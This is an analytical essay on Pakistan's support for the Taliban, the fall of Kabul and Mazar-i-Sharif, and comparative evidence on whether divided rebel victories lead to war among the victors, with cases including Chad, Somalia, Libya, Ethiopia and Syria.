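In November 1996, the scholar Fred Halliday argued that Pakistan had set up the Taliban as a semi-regular army in 1994 and supplied their guns, money and fuel. The Nation's *September 27, 1996* reprints his article. The declassified American documents are less definite about the early period. *The Taliban File* (Gandhi, 2003) and *Pakistan* (Elias, 2007) publish and summarise many of them for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

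| When | Reported support | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1994 | Artillery cover from Pakistan's Frontier Corps for the capture of the Spin Boldak depot | An unnamed source in an American cable (Gandhi) |
| 1994 | Ammunition, on one occasion only | A Taliban official, speaking in February 1996 (Elias) |
| Bhutto's term, 1993–96 | Telephone and radio networks; repairs to roads, Kandahar airport and fighter jets | The journalist Ahmed Rashid, cited by Human Rights Watch |
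| 1995 | Fuel, training, logistics and modest sums of money | A Russian embassy official (Elias) |
| October 1996 | Food and fuel, and ammunition in disguised convoys that left at night | American intelligence (Elias) |
| November 1996 | Frontier Corps men for command, training and sometimes combat | American intelligence (Elias) |

The firmest reports of military aid date from the weeks after the Taliban took Kabul. For the previous two years, most of the evidence comes from single sources, several of them anonymous. Human Rights Watch also cites changes in how well the Taliban fought. Their skills improved abruptly before several decisive battles and declined just as abruptly in August 1998, when, according to Western military observers, Pakistan withdrew its advisers during a crisis with Iran. This pattern suggests outside help, but the Taliban also had officers and soldiers of the old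 army in their ranks and could have learned from their defeats. In January 1997 the American embassy in Islamabad thought that Pakistani military advice was probably not very important, because the Taliban did quite well on their own.

The amount of money is also uncertain. Pakistan put its total aid up to the end of 1996 at 20 million rupees, about half a million dollars. *The Taliban File Part III* (Gandhi, 2004) quotes the American ambassador, Thomas Simons, who objected that this figure left out wheat, fuel and the busloads of teenage volunteers who went to the front after a day or two of training. "That," he wrote, "was Pakistan's real aid." The Taliban official who spoke in 1996 said Pakistan had also used Afghan traders to pass money to the movement, so some of what looked like private support may have come from the state.

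Pakistan had much less control over the Taliban than Halliday's account implies. In December 1995 the State Department judged that Pakistan's influence "falls short of being able to call the shots", and the following April the head of the Pakistani army called the Taliban a millstone around his country's neck. Pakistani help made the Taliban much stronger, especially after 1995, but it does not explain why so many commanders around Kandahar gave up without a fight in the first months.

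### Hekmatyar's defeat and the first attack on Kabul

Hekmatyar was the first party leader to face the Taliban, and he did so alone. In January 1995 the Taliban routed his commanders at Ghazni and Maidan Shahr, south-west of Kabul. By February he was caught between the Taliban and Massoud, and he fled.

Dostum was still Hekmatyar's ally but had little reason to see the Taliban as his problem. Pakistani officials had told him they could take care of the Taliban, and he had agreed to cooperate in opening trade routes. Taliban envoys had visited him in Mazar-i-Sharif and assured him they had no ambitions in the north. Elias dates these meetings to December 1995, but the cable that reports them is from January 1995, so they probably took place in December 1994, a few weeks before the attack on Hekmatyar.

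The feud between Massoud and Wahdat gave the Taliban their next opening. In March, Mazari surrendered his lines, which let them enter the capital without having to storm it. But by 12 March Massoud had pushed them back to Charasyab, and a week later he drove them out of there too. As they retreated, they fired rockets into Kabul, and the city's hospitals reported treating more than 1,000 people. One resident told the Washington Post that people now saw the Taliban as "just another group of warriors".

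Mazari was the first leader of a major faction to put himself under Taliban protection, and within weeks he died as their prisoner. The Taliban said that he had died in a helicopter crash, but Amnesty International feared that they had deliberately killed him and other Wahdat leaders.

Until March 1995 the Taliban had mostly fought isolated commanders, or enemies who were already fighting someone else. Massoud's army was the first large, experienced force to concentrate on them, and it beat them in less than two weeks. An alliance between Massoud and Hekmatyar that winter might well have stopped the Taliban south of Kabul, but Massoud had endured Hekmatyar's rocket attacks for almost three years and welcomed his defeat.

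### The fall of Herat

The Taliban also failed at first in the west. A Taliban army of 6,000 advanced on Herat but ran short of ammunition, and in April 1995 government troops defeated it and pushed it nearly 100 kilometres back towards Kandahar. Some analysts thought the movement was finished.

In August the government's troops advanced again, and the Taliban, now retrained and re-equipped, ambushed the leading units. Taliban fighters in pickup trucks, many carrying anti-aircraft guns or rocket launchers, drove across open country around the main force and cut the roads to its supply depots. Each time the government's troops tried to form a new line, the fighters drove around it. According to Human Rights Watch, Pakistan had helped deliver the trucks, and the tactics were new to the war. The Taliban took the Shindand air base and then, in early September, Herat. Ismail Khan escaped to Iran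 with 300 to 600 followers. An American who saw the city fall blamed Khan's political and military ineptitude and described the Taliban as well organised, well financed and disciplined.

The Taliban won this campaign on the battlefield, but the divisions among the other factions gave them time to recover from their defeats. In June, Hekmatyar said he had no objection to an alliance with the Taliban, and Iran's news agency reported that he had committed at least 2,000 men to them. When Herat fell, Massoud's troops were still attacking Hekmatyar's forces. A month later, Pakistan's foreign minister told American officials that his government was mainly advising Rabbani's opponents to unite against him. Hekmatyar and Pakistan, his former patron, were still balancing against the government in Kabul, although it had just lost the west of the country to the Taliban, a stronger enemy.

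### The fall of Kabul

The Taliban attacked Kabul again in the autumn of 1995 and, as before, lost many men and much equipment. Massoud's lines held into the following summer. Meanwhile, his old enemies began to join his side. Wahdat made peace with Rabbani in January 1996, and in June Hekmatyar moved into the capital as prime minister, three years after the Islamabad Accord had given him the post.

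The reconciliation with Hekmatyar came too late to change the balance, because he had lost most of his arsenal and much of his following in the south. Dostum stayed in the north and sent no army to defend the capital.

On 11 September 1996 the Taliban took Jalalabad, whose council of commanders had stayed neutral in the war for Kabul, so no other faction had promised to defend the city. The Taliban then attacked Sarobi, the key to the government's defences east of Kabul. As at Herat, they drove around the defenders over rough ground and attacked from the flanks. Massoud withdrew his army to the north, Rabbani fled, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 27 September.

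Accounts differ on what mattered most in this last campaign. Human Rights Watch emphasises speed and technical skill, while Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, mentions that the Taliban bought local commanders with cash on the way to Kabul. Christia writes that by the time they reached the capital, the Taliban's ranks were full of men who had once fought for someone else. The speed of the advance is consistent with all three explanations, but money and defections had not been enough to take Kabul in 1995, when Massoud's army could still defend every approach the Taliban tried.

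### Joining the likely winner

Christia holds that constantly changing alliances kept any mujahideen faction from gaining the upper hand, which eventually let the Taliban persuade many factions to join them. Joining the Taliban in this way would be bandwagoning. She quotes the reporter Dexter Filkins, who wrote that the Taliban might have 4,000 soldiers one day and half that number the next because whole groups had changed sides. He added that the bargaining continued until the end of a battle.

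The early surrenders around Kandahar fit the idea only at a local level. In November 1994 nobody could have been confident that 2,500 students would rule Afghanistan, but they were already stronger than any single checkpoint commander, and these commanders could rarely count on their neighbours for help. Hekmatyar's offer of an alliance in June 1995 does not fit at all, because it came after three months of Taliban defeats. He seems to have wanted help against Massoud, who was then winning.

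Bribes make the later defections harder to interpret. A commander who took money and switched sides may have done it for the money or because he expected to lose anyway. Both motives probably grew stronger together, since a commander whose side was losing had less to gain from staying loyal.

The Taliban normally required defectors to disarm. A man with a roadblock and a few dozen fighters could accept this and keep his life and perhaps his property, but a leader with an army and several provinces would lose his only means of making the Taliban keep their side of the bargain.

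### The Northern Alliance and Malik's bargain

The loss of Kabul united factions that four years of mediation had failed to bring together. Within weeks, Massoud, Dostum and Wahdat, now under Karim Khalili, formed a common front in the north. Most outsiders called it the Northern Alliance, and it later took the name United Front. Hekmatyar's party also joined. The alliance is a clear case of balancing, because these former enemies now faced a force stronger than any of them. By this time, however, the Taliban held the capital and most of the country.

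The alliance remained shaky. Human Rights Watch's *Crisis of Impunity* calls it a loose coalition, and in August 1997 a source told the American embassy in Islamabad that the alliance would fall apart if the Taliban stopped attacking. One of its members had changed sides twice by then.

Malik, Dostum's second-in-command, overthrew him in May 1997 and let the Taliban into Mazar-i-Sharif. According to Human Rights Watch's *Summary and Recommendations*, the Taliban broke their power-sharing deal with Malik and began disarming the local forces. Resistance began in the city's Hazara neighbourhoods, whose people had not been part of the deal. The Taliban were trapped in unfamiliar streets, and their opponents killed hundreds of them. Malik's men and others took at least 2,000 more prisoner, then shot them and threw their bodies into wells or left them in the desert. Most analysts blame Malik for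 many of these executions.

This account gives Malik's second thoughts a smaller role than Christia's does. Whatever he had concluded about his share of power, the Hazaras started fighting before he could decide the outcome alone. The Taliban demanded that their opponents disarm, as they had in Kandahar, but here those men belonged to organised armies that could still refuse.

Malik's second change of side did not help him either. Dostum came back from exile, many of Malik's troops defected to him, and Malik fled to Iran. In September 1997 the Taliban attacked Mazar-i-Sharif again and failed. As they retreated, they massacred Hazara civilians in the village of Qizilabad.

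The northern factions then resumed their own quarrels. In March 1998, according to the Afghanistan Justice Project, fifteen Wahdat soldiers died in a clash with Dostum's men at Hairatan, and Wahdat retaliated against Dostum's remaining positions in Mazar-i-Sharif. The fighting was so heavy that Red Cross staff could not leave their building until the commanders agreed to a truce. Troops from all the factions were robbing and kidnapping people in the city, and residents held mass demonstrations against them. The Taliban had already taken Kabul from these allies and were still within reach of Mazar-i-Sharif, but the common threat had only limited power to unite them.

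The Taliban had learned from 1997, and when they attacked again in July 1998, they demanded guarantees that defectors would not betray them. This time their partners were Pashtun militia commanders from Balkh, just outside the city, who had belonged to Hekmatyar's party. Wahdat's men had reportedly raped and looted in their district a few weeks earlier, to keep its Pashtuns from helping the Taliban. Several commanders changed sides because of those attacks, others because they disliked Hekmatyar's overtures to Shia clerics, and some because the Taliban paid them.

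The Balkh commanders moved in behind Wahdat's main force, which was camped west of Mazar-i-Sharif. Human Rights Watch estimates that 1,500 to 3,000 men were there and that the attackers killed nearly all of them. Some opposition commanders had already left, and Jamiat's fighters had reportedly looted their own office. The Taliban took the city on 8 August 1998, and by that autumn they held almost 90 per cent of Afghanistan.

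### Peace inside the Taliban, war outside

The Taliban never split into rival armies that fought each other, as the mujahideen had in 1992. They had a single leader and a council in Kandahar, and they usually disarmed commanders who joined instead of letting them keep a region and an army. Even so, a Taliban official told American diplomats in early 1996 that divisions were growing, and Christia reproduces an undated decree in which Omar begs his followers to stop accusing each other, because it "may result in our destruction". Pakistani religious parties also sent volunteer units under their own commanders, who often acted on their own judgement.

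The Taliban's victory is weaker evidence for the benefits of a dominant faction than it may seem. The Taliban won as one organisation, not as the strongest member of a coalition, so they had no partners to share the state with. Their case supports the idea that a single victor avoids a war over the spoils, but it provides little evidence about whether the strongest partner in an alliance can keep the others at peace after a joint victory. The only time the Taliban tried to take over an ally's army, in Mazar-i-Sharif, the attempt led to a battle.

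The Taliban's dominance did not end the war. Massoud held out in the north-east until 2001 with supplies from Iran and Russia. Defeating almost all their rivals was evidently not enough to make the rest surrender, especially where the Taliban had given them reason to fear defeat.

The capture of Mazar-i-Sharif in 1998 was the worst example. The Taliban first shot at almost anyone in the streets, then searched house by house for Hazara, Tajik and Uzbek men. They killed many Hazara men and boys on the spot, largely in revenge for the prisoners killed in 1997. Human Rights Watch thinks at least 2,000 people may have died in the city. The Taliban packed thousands of detainees into lorries, and in two known cases nearly everyone inside a closed container died of heat or suffocation. The Afghanistan Justice Project's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* lists later Taliban massacres, including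 those at Sar-i Pul in 1999–2000, Robatak in 2000 and Yakaolang in 2001.

The new Taliban governor, Manon Niazi, told Hazaras in mosques across Mazar-i-Sharif to become Sunnis, leave Afghanistan or risk being killed. Checkpoint commanders in the south had given up their weapons in 1994 on far better terms. Some Hazara leaders still submitted. Muhammad Akbari, who had led the wing of Wahdat that sided with Massoud against Mazari, allied himself with the Taliban in 1998. In return he stayed in the Hazarajat and chose men for local posts until 2001.

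## Do divided rebel victories lead to war among the victors elsewhere?

The mujahideen won as several armies and then fought each other for four years, while the Taliban won as one army and did not fight among themselves. Two victories in one country are not enough to establish that division among the winners caused the difference. The general claim about divided victories also combines three predictions that need separate evidence. Divided victors may be more likely than united ones to go to war with each other, their wars may last longer, and those wars may do more damage.

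The evidence is thin because rebels seldom win. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, cite estimates that range from about 10 per cent of civil wars since 1945 to a third, depending on what counts as a victory. Only a fraction of these victories involved several groups with none dominant.

### Rivals who win together

*In the Shadow of Rivalry* (Zeigler 2013) came close to testing the first prediction. Zeigler assembled data on alliances between rebel groups in civil wars from 1944 to 2001. He found that alliances marked by rivalry were more likely to win, but also more likely to precede another civil war, whether or not the first had ended in victory.

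Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, add that in Zeigler's data roughly 75 per cent of rebel alliances joined groups that had fought each other before or were ideologically opposed. The mujahideen fit both descriptions, but most rebel alliances fit at least one. In effect, Zeigler was comparing the typical rebel alliance with the quarter whose members had neither fought each other before nor been ideologically opposed. Also, his measure of renewed war counts wars between a victorious coalition and a group it had excluded, as well as wars between former allies.

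Conflict after a civil war does often arise between former allies, however. Atlas and Licklider (1999), in *Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement*, studied four negotiated settlements: Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1980, Chad in 1987 and Lebanon in 1989. In all four, the critical conflict afterwards was between groups that had been on the same side, and in Zimbabwe and Lebanon it again reached the level of civil war. These wars ended in compromise, so the former allies still had a common opponent, which the mujahideen lacked after April 1992.

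### Why rivalry might help a coalition win

Niou and Zeigler's model offers one explanation for the surprising link between victory and relapse into war. Three players hold resources that total 1 unit. Each chooses how much to spend on fighting and keeps the rest. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on fighting, and the winners take what the losers have left. Allies divide those gains in proportion to what each spent.

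If three players each have a third of the resources and all fight each other, each spends 2/9 of the total, or two thirds of what it has. If two of them ally and trust each other completely, each ally spends only 8/81 of the total, or about 30 per cent of what it has, because each is tempted to leave the fighting to the other. The third player spends 20/81 against the alliance's combined 16/81, so the alliance has only a 44 per cent chance of winning although it has twice the resources.

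Rivalry changes this calculation. If the alliance might collapse, an ally's army also protects it from its partner, so both allies arm more heavily. Their joint chance of victory rises and the outsider is always worse off. Weak allies have to arm most, relative to their size. The model then gives a player a choice between two possible partners, with different risks of the alliance collapsing:

| Strengths of the player and its two possible partners | Risk of collapse with the first partner | Risk of collapse with the second partner | Better choice |
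|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.30 | 0.10 | The first, despite the higher risk |
| 0.3; partners 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | The first, which is no stronger than the player |
| 0.3; partners 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | The second, which is the strongest of the three |

A weaker player should join the strongest one only if the strongest poses very little threat to it, but it can safely ally with an enemy of its own size. This is consistent with Christia's argument about the danger of a strong ally and with the African evidence that evenly matched rebels cooperate more. It also implies that coalitions without a dominant faction will be common.

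Zeigler also identified the relative size of allies as a possible factor when he compared two civil wars fought by competitive alliances. He suggested that relative size, foreign involvement and electoral institutions could each ease the competition or make it worse, but two cases are too few to measure their effects.

The mujahideen do not fit the model's assumption that an ally uses everything it has bought to fight the common enemy as well as they fit the rest of the model. At Jalalabad in 1989 the groups held back from helping their rivals, and Hekmatyar still had large stocks of weapons when Najibullah fell. An ally that expects a second war, against its partners, can save its army for it. Rivalry then makes the coalition better armed but no more effective against the common enemy, and the weapons are still there when it wins.

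### Why rebel victories can still look stable

The best-known objection comes from Toft (2010), who found in *Ending Civil Wars*, a study of civil wars from 1940 to 2002, that wars were more likely to recur after a negotiated settlement than after a victory by one side, and that rebel victories were especially likely to secure the peace. If she is right, the war among the mujahideen was an unusual outcome of a rebel victory. Nathan disputed her conclusions about recurrence, and the two debated them in *Civil war settlements and the prospects for peace*.

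Toft compared rebel victories with other ways that civil wars end, so the average relapse rate she found for rebel victories can be low even if divided victories are very dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rebels win 100 wars, 80 as a single organisation and 20 as a divided coalition. If 5 per cent of the united victories and half of the divided ones lead to another war, the relapse rate for all rebel victories is only 14 per cent. A government choosing between a settlement and a rebel victory would therefore need to know whether the rebels about to win were united or divided.

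Some researchers treat a civil war as over only after a period without serious fighting. Under that rule, Afghanistan's war would count as continuing through 1992, not as a rebel victory followed by a new war, because the victors were shooting at each other in Kabul within days. Excluding the worst divided victories in this way would make rebel victories as a whole look safer than they are.

In *Theorising Variation in Political Stability in the Aftermath of Rebel Victories*, Wedgwood Young used battle-death counts and found that the violence countries suffered after a rebel victory varied considerably.

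Toft illustrated her argument with Uganda, where a single organisation, Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army, took power in 1986 and still governs. An earlier victory, in 1979, was divided, and the winning alliance lasted a much shorter time. The Tanzanian army and a loose front of exile groups overthrew Idi Amin that year. Museveni and Milton Obote, a former president, were both on the winning side, but they fell out over a disputed election in December 1980, and Museveni went to war against Obote within two months.

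The unity of Museveni's movement prevented a war among the winners, but it did not bring peace to Uganda after 1986. Rebels in the north, who drew on soldiers of the defeated army and later included the Lord's Resistance Army, fought his government for about twenty years.

### Two victories in the Central African Republic

Wedgwood Young and Florea argue that researchers have grouped very different events together as rebel victories. They distinguish these victories by how much of a threat the defeated regime still poses, how much the victory depended on foreign states, and how fragmented the rebels are.

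The Afghan victories of 1992 and 2001 show why it helps to separate fragmentation among the winners from the threat posed by the old regime and from foreign military involvement. The winners were fragmented both times. In 1992 the old regime posed little threat, since its officers had joined the winning factions, and no foreign army took part. In 2001 the defeated Taliban survived across the border in Pakistan, and American air power had decided the war. Fragmentation alone does not explain why the two victories had different results.

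Wedgwood Young and Florea apply their scheme to two victories in the Central African Republic. In March 2003 François Bozizé, a former army chief, seized the capital, Bangui, with Chadian help. Ten years later an alliance called Seleka overthrew him. It had formed only months earlier from several rebel groups, mostly from the north-east, and included many fighters from Chad and Sudan. Its leader, Michel Djotodia, became president but never controlled the groups that had put him in power.

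The second victory led to far worse violence. Seleka's men looted and killed across the country. Djotodia announced in September 2013 that the alliance was dissolved, but this did not stop them. Militias known as anti-balaka, which included soldiers loyal to Bozizé, attacked Bangui in December, and Djotodia resigned the next month. Former Seleka groups later fought each other too, most seriously from late 2016.

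This comparison only partly supports the claim about fragmentation. Seleka's disunity made its fighters harder to control, but in the main war of 2013 the victors fought their victims and supporters of the old regime. The war among the victors came later and was smaller. Bozizé's 2003 victory was more unified, but new rebellions still broke out in the north within about three years.

Wedgwood Young and Florea don't claim that their three conditions explain everything. They list the length and intensity of the war, economic development and later foreign intervention among the factors that a statistical test would have to control for. They also note a contrary argument by the political scientist Philip Martin, who holds that a serious threat, including one from rival rebels, can strengthen a victorious regime. The threat gives the winners a reason to share posts with their own commanders, and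 gives those commanders less chance to build local power. On this view, it matters a great deal whether the threat comes from outside or within the winning group.

### Whether ideology matters more

In *When Rebels Win*, Thaler (2025) explains the same variety by what the rebels believed. He classifies movements by how far they wanted to transform society and whether they meant to benefit the whole population or only a narrow group. He argues that these aims shape how leaders discipline their men during the war and what they do with the state afterwards. Movements with broad, transformative aims tend to build institutions. Those he calls opportunistic-exclusive seek personal power and wealth, and neglect the state.

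Thaler did more than a year of interviews and archival work on Nicaragua, Liberia and Uganda, and extended the argument to Angola, Algeria, Iran and Afghanistan. In an earlier summary of the project, *When the Rebels Win*, he contrasts the powerful states that rebels built in China, Cuba and Ethiopia with weak ones in Chad, Kosovo and Liberia.

However, ideology can't replace the balance of power as an explanation for the fighting in Kabul. Thaler's theory is mainly about what one organisation does with a state it controls, but Hekmatyar and Massoud both led organised movements that wanted to govern. When two movements like these claim the same state, their ambitions may make it harder for them to share it.

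His examples of strong states also come from wars that a single movement won or clearly led. *From Rebelling to Ruling*, a study of African cases, argues that rebels' success in capturing a state depends on how power was distributed between the rebel organisations before victory, and on the communal structure within them. Ideology may still matter earlier, if it helps one movement absorb or destroy its rivals during the war.

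### Where divided victors fought

The table compares eight victories other than the one in 1992. It leans towards famous cases, so it can't show how often divided victors go to war.

| Victory | Balance among the winners | Foreign troops afterwards | Fighting among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad, 1979 | Several northern armies, none dominant | French, then Libyan | War in the capital from March 1980 |
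| Nicaragua, 1979 | Three wings of one movement, with equal seats in the leadership | Cuban advisers | None between the wings, though some former allies rebelled |
| Ethiopia, 1991 | One party led the coalition in the capital; a separate army held Eritrea | None | A short campaign in 1992; war with Eritrea from 1998 |
| Somalia, 1991 | Clan-based movements, none dominant | None until late 1992 | War in the capital from November 1991 |
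| Afghanistan, 2001 | The old factions, none dominant | American army and an international force | Local clashes only |
| Libya, 2011 | Many city and regional militias | None | Civil war from 2014 |
| Central African Republic, 2013 | A loose alliance | African, then French and UN | Smaller wars between former members, mainly from 2016 |
| Syria, 2024 | One leading faction, with several armed rivals | Turkish and American | Clashes, then a short campaign in January 2026 |

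Chad is the closest parallel to Kabul. Chad's government collapsed in 1979 under pressure from northern rebels who had long been split, and eleven factions formed a government of national unity that November. It lasted four months before its defence minister, Hissène Habré, and its president, Goukouni Oueddei, went to war for control of the capital, N'Djamena. Their forces shelled each other across the city for nine months, until a Libyan force intervened on Goukouni's side and drove Habré out. The Libyans left in late 1981, and Habré took the city the following June.

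Somalia followed a similar course. President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991 as the United Somali Congress took the city. Within days, a group in the Congress proclaimed Ali Mahdi Mohamed, a hotel owner, president without consulting the other rebel movements. The group also ignored the Congress's own main commander, General Mohamed Farah Aidid. From November, the two men's forces fought with artillery in central Mogadishu. The best-known contemporary estimate is about 14,000 dead in four months.

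The Somali National Movement, which had fought Barre in the north-west, stayed out of the battle for Mogadishu and declared an independent Somaliland in May 1991. Somaliland had internal fighting in the following years, but it did not fight the southern movements for the capital. The Somali victors who went to war with each other in 1991 were those who wanted to control the same city, much as in Afghanistan.

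Libya also fits the pattern, though war took longer to come. Militias from Misrata, Zintan, Benghazi and many other towns overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO aircraft, but none was strong enough to rule the others. They clashed repeatedly over airports, roads and ministries, yet the country held a mostly peaceful election in July 2012 and its interim council handed over power on time. Full civil war began only in 2014, when General Khalifa Haftar launched an offensive in the east and rival coalitions fought for Tripoli's airport. The country then had two governments. The interval of nearly three years suggests that a divided victory creates a danger of war but does not make it certain, and that oil revenue, which paid militias on every side, could delay it.

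### Where they mostly did not

The Tigray People's Liberation Front led the coalition that took Addis Ababa in May 1991. It had created or sponsored most of its partners, and its army was by far the strongest in Ethiopia proper. The Oromo Liberation Front, a separate movement with its own troops, joined the transitional government but walked out before local elections in June 1992. The coalition's army defeated it within weeks and captured thousands of its fighters.

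The theory of a dominant faction predicts this. The Oromo front could fight, but not for long, so its opponent's dominance shortened the war but did not prevent it. The front's decision to fight at all is harder to explain, since a weaker party should have foreseen the result and accepted poor terms.

The Tigrayan front also had an ally of equal strength, the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which captured Asmara, the Eritrean capital, in the same week that the Tigrayan front took Addis Ababa. Neither could easily have conquered the other, and they agreed to separate. Eritreans voted for independence in 1993, and the two governments stayed on good terms for several years. In 1998 they went to war over their border, and tens of thousands of soldiers died.

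The two evenly matched victors kept the peace for seven years because each had its own capital. Partition had removed the quarrel over who should govern, but it left an unmarked border with a large army on each side. The Peshawar factions could not choose partition, because their neighbours and patrons recognised only one Afghanistan.

Nicaragua is a better candidate for a divided victory without war among the victors. The Sandinista National Liberation Front had split into three wings in the 1970s over whether to rely on peasants, urban workers or a broad alliance with the middle class. They reunited in March 1979, four months before they took power, and gave each wing three seats on a nine-member directorate. The wing with most of the fighters accepted equal seats. The directorate governed for more than ten years without the wings taking up arms against each other.

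Nicaragua shows that an equal division of posts can hold, but under conditions the mujahideen did not have. The three wings shared a name, founders and doctrine, which fits Thaler's emphasis on ideology better than a theory based on power. Within about two years they also had a common enemy again, the Contras, a rebel army that the American government financed, which fits Martin's argument. Even so, some allies left, including Edén Pastora, the movement's most famous commander, who took up arms against the government in 1983.

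### The same factions in 2001

Afghanistan's own second divided victory is more informative because so much was the same as in the first. On 13 November 2001, after five weeks of American bombing, Northern Alliance troops entered Kabul, although the American government had asked them to stay out. They were largely the men who had fought over the city in the 1990s, and no faction was dominant. Jamiat again held the capital, Dostum was again strong in the north, Ismail Khan returned to Herat, and Wahdat and Sayyaf's party were both on the winning side.

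In December 2001 Afghan delegations met near Bonn and agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun who, like Mojaddedi in 1992, had no army of his own. Jamiat's leaders took the ministries of defence, the interior and foreign affairs, so the division of posts was no fairer than in the Peshawar Accord. But the agreement also called for armed groups to leave Kabul and for an international force to help secure the city. About 5,000 foreign troops arrived over the following months.

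The factions did not fight for Kabul again, though Dostum's men clashed repeatedly with those of a Jamiat commander, Atta Muhammad, around Mazar-i-Sharif, and Ismail Khan fought a local rival near Herat. The war that followed was between the new government, with its foreign allies, and the defeated Taliban.

A force of 5,000 could not have beaten the factions on its own, since Fahim alone commanded more men. But American aircraft could have destroyed any column that moved on the city, and American officers were paying many of the commanders. Each leader also had reason to expect that a rival who attacked him would lose. Nobody could have guaranteed that in 1992, and Christia's theory implies that such a guarantee should matter.

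Other things had changed by late 2001. Massoud was dead, killed by al-Qaeda two days before the attacks on the United States, and Hekmatyar was in exile in Iran. The leaders had all lost the previous war to the Taliban, who were still nearby. Foreign aid made a place in the government more valuable than a ruined district of Kabul had ever been. It is impossible to say how much each change contributed, but the comparison is strong evidence against the idea that these factions, with their ethnic divisions and memories, were bound to fight whenever they won together.

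But foreign protection also let the leaders avoid settling how they would share power without it. The government they had joined collapsed as the American army withdrew in 2021.

### Syria since December 2024

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist faction that had ruled the north-western province of Idlib, began an offensive in late November 2024 and reached Damascus on 8 December. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Other armed groups had contributed to the government's collapse or gained from it. Rebels from the south entered the capital at about the same time, Turkish-backed factions held parts of the north, and the American-backed, Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces controlled much of the north-east. The victory came too late for Thaler to discuss in depth, but in UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states — and others break them* he cites Turkey's role in Syria as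 an example of how a foreign sponsor can make a rebel victory more likely.

Judged by numbers of fighters, the rebel victory in Syria looked fragmented. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had perhaps 30,000, fewer than the Syrian Democratic Forces claimed. But it had spent years defeating or absorbing its rivals in Idlib, which none of the mujahideen parties managed to do with theirs, and it had an administration ready to take over the ministries. In January 2025 leaders of the main rebel factions named its head, Ahmed al-Sharaa, president and announced that their factions would dissolve into a new army, though many kept their men together under the same commanders.

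The victors did not fight a general war among themselves, but many people were killed. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists ambushed government troops on the Syrian coast, fighters from several former factions massacred members of the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. A UN inquiry estimated that about 1,400 people died, mostly civilians. In July, more than a thousand people died in the southern province of Suwayda, where government forces intervened in fighting between Druze militias and Bedouin tribes. Commanders who had joined the new army either could not control their men or did not want to.

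The risk of a war between large armies was greatest in the north-east. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) had agreed in March 2025 to merge with the state by the end of the year, but the two sides could not settle the terms. The government attacked in January 2026. Arab tribes in SDF territory changed sides, and the SDF lost the provinces of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor within days. On 30 January it agreed to integrate its remaining troops and institutions into the state.

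The first fourteen months after Assad's fall therefore resemble Ethiopia in 1991 and 1992 more than Kabul. With foreign support, one faction was strong enough to impose terms on its largest rival in a short campaign. Turkey backed the government, and the United States did not defend its old partner. If Turkey and the United States had each armed their own client for a long fight, the result might have been much closer to Afghanistan's.

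### Few cases, hindsight and shared causes

Syria also shows how hard it is to identify a dominant faction in advance. An observer who counted fighters in December 2024 could reasonably have concluded that there wasn't one. The government's quick success in January 2026 makes it look dominant, but if researchers infer dominance from the result, no case could disprove the theory. In Somalia, the United Somali Congress held the capital in January 1991 and might have counted as the dominant faction, but it turned out to be two armies.

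A fair test would rate each coalition using only what people knew on the day the government fell: who held which ground, who commanded and paid whom, and whether the strongest group had already absorbed its rivals. It would then follow every case, including the uneventful ones. There were only about two dozen rebel victories between 1989 and 2015, and perhaps half involved more than one serious armed group. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three could change the answer.

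Division and renewed war may also have common causes. Mason's *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War* (2007) reviews the research on why civil wars begin and recur. Poverty is the most consistent predictor; one study he cites associates 1,000 dollars less in income per head with a 41 per cent greater risk. Relapse is common whoever wins. In one of the main datasets, 108 civil wars took place in 54 countries, 28 of which had more than one. Several small rebel groups can easily survive in a poor state with few roads and little revenue, and any winner will find it hard to govern. Such a state might have another war even if one group had won alone.

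Comparing victories within the same country partly avoids this problem, since Uganda was poor in both 1979 and 1986 and Afghanistan in both 1992 and 2001. These pairs suggest that division matters, but mainly for who fights whom. Uganda in 1986 and the Central African Republic in 2003 had fairly unified winners, who soon faced rebellions by people outside the winning group. The winners fought each other in Uganda after 1979, Chad, Somalia and Afghanistan in 1992.

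The prediction that divided victors are more likely to fight each other is probably right, at least where they all want the same capital and no outside army stops them. Part of it is true by definition, since an organisation that wins alone has no fellow victors to fight. The testable part is whether a dominant faction keeps the peace inside a coalition. The evidence on this comes from Ethiopia, Syria and a few similar cases, and in both Ethiopia and Syria the strongest faction still had to fight.

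### How long the victors fight

The claim that these wars last longer has much less support. Aidid and Ali Mahdi fought over Mogadishu for four months before a ceasefire, although Somalia had no functioning national government for many years afterwards. Habré and Goukouni fought over Chad's capital for a little over two years, with an interruption. Libya's war stopped and restarted between 2014 and the ceasefire of October 2020. In Afghanistan, the fight for Kabul lasted more than four years before one side won.

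Wars between united victors and outsiders often lasted longer than wars among the victors themselves. Museveni's government fought in northern Uganda for about two decades, as did the Taliban against the government formed in 2001. Rebels in a distant province or across a border can survive for years without winning anything. Victors fighting over a capital are within range of each other, and one of them usually loses the city eventually.

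Foreign support may explain why some of these wars lasted longer than others better than the number of winners does. The longest pause in Libya's fighting began after Turkey sent drones, advisers and Syrian fighters to save the government in Tripoli in 2020, while Russia and the United Arab Emirates were backing Haftar. Neither coalition could then expect to defeat the other. Earlier in the war, the same foreign rivalry had kept both sides armed. Even without patrons, evenly matched factions with plentiful weapons can prolong a war, as they probably would have in Kabul.

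### How much damage they do

*Competing for the Crown*, a 2015 study of African conflicts between 1989 and 2010, offers the most direct evidence on harm to civilians. Its monthly data show that rebels attacked civilians more in periods when rival factions were fighting each other. The mere presence of several groups did not have the same effect. Kabul fits this pattern well, since the abductions in the west of the city began when Ittehad and Wahdat started fighting, although both had been in the resistance for years. But the African groups were still at war with governments, so the study doesn't show whether victors behave the same way.

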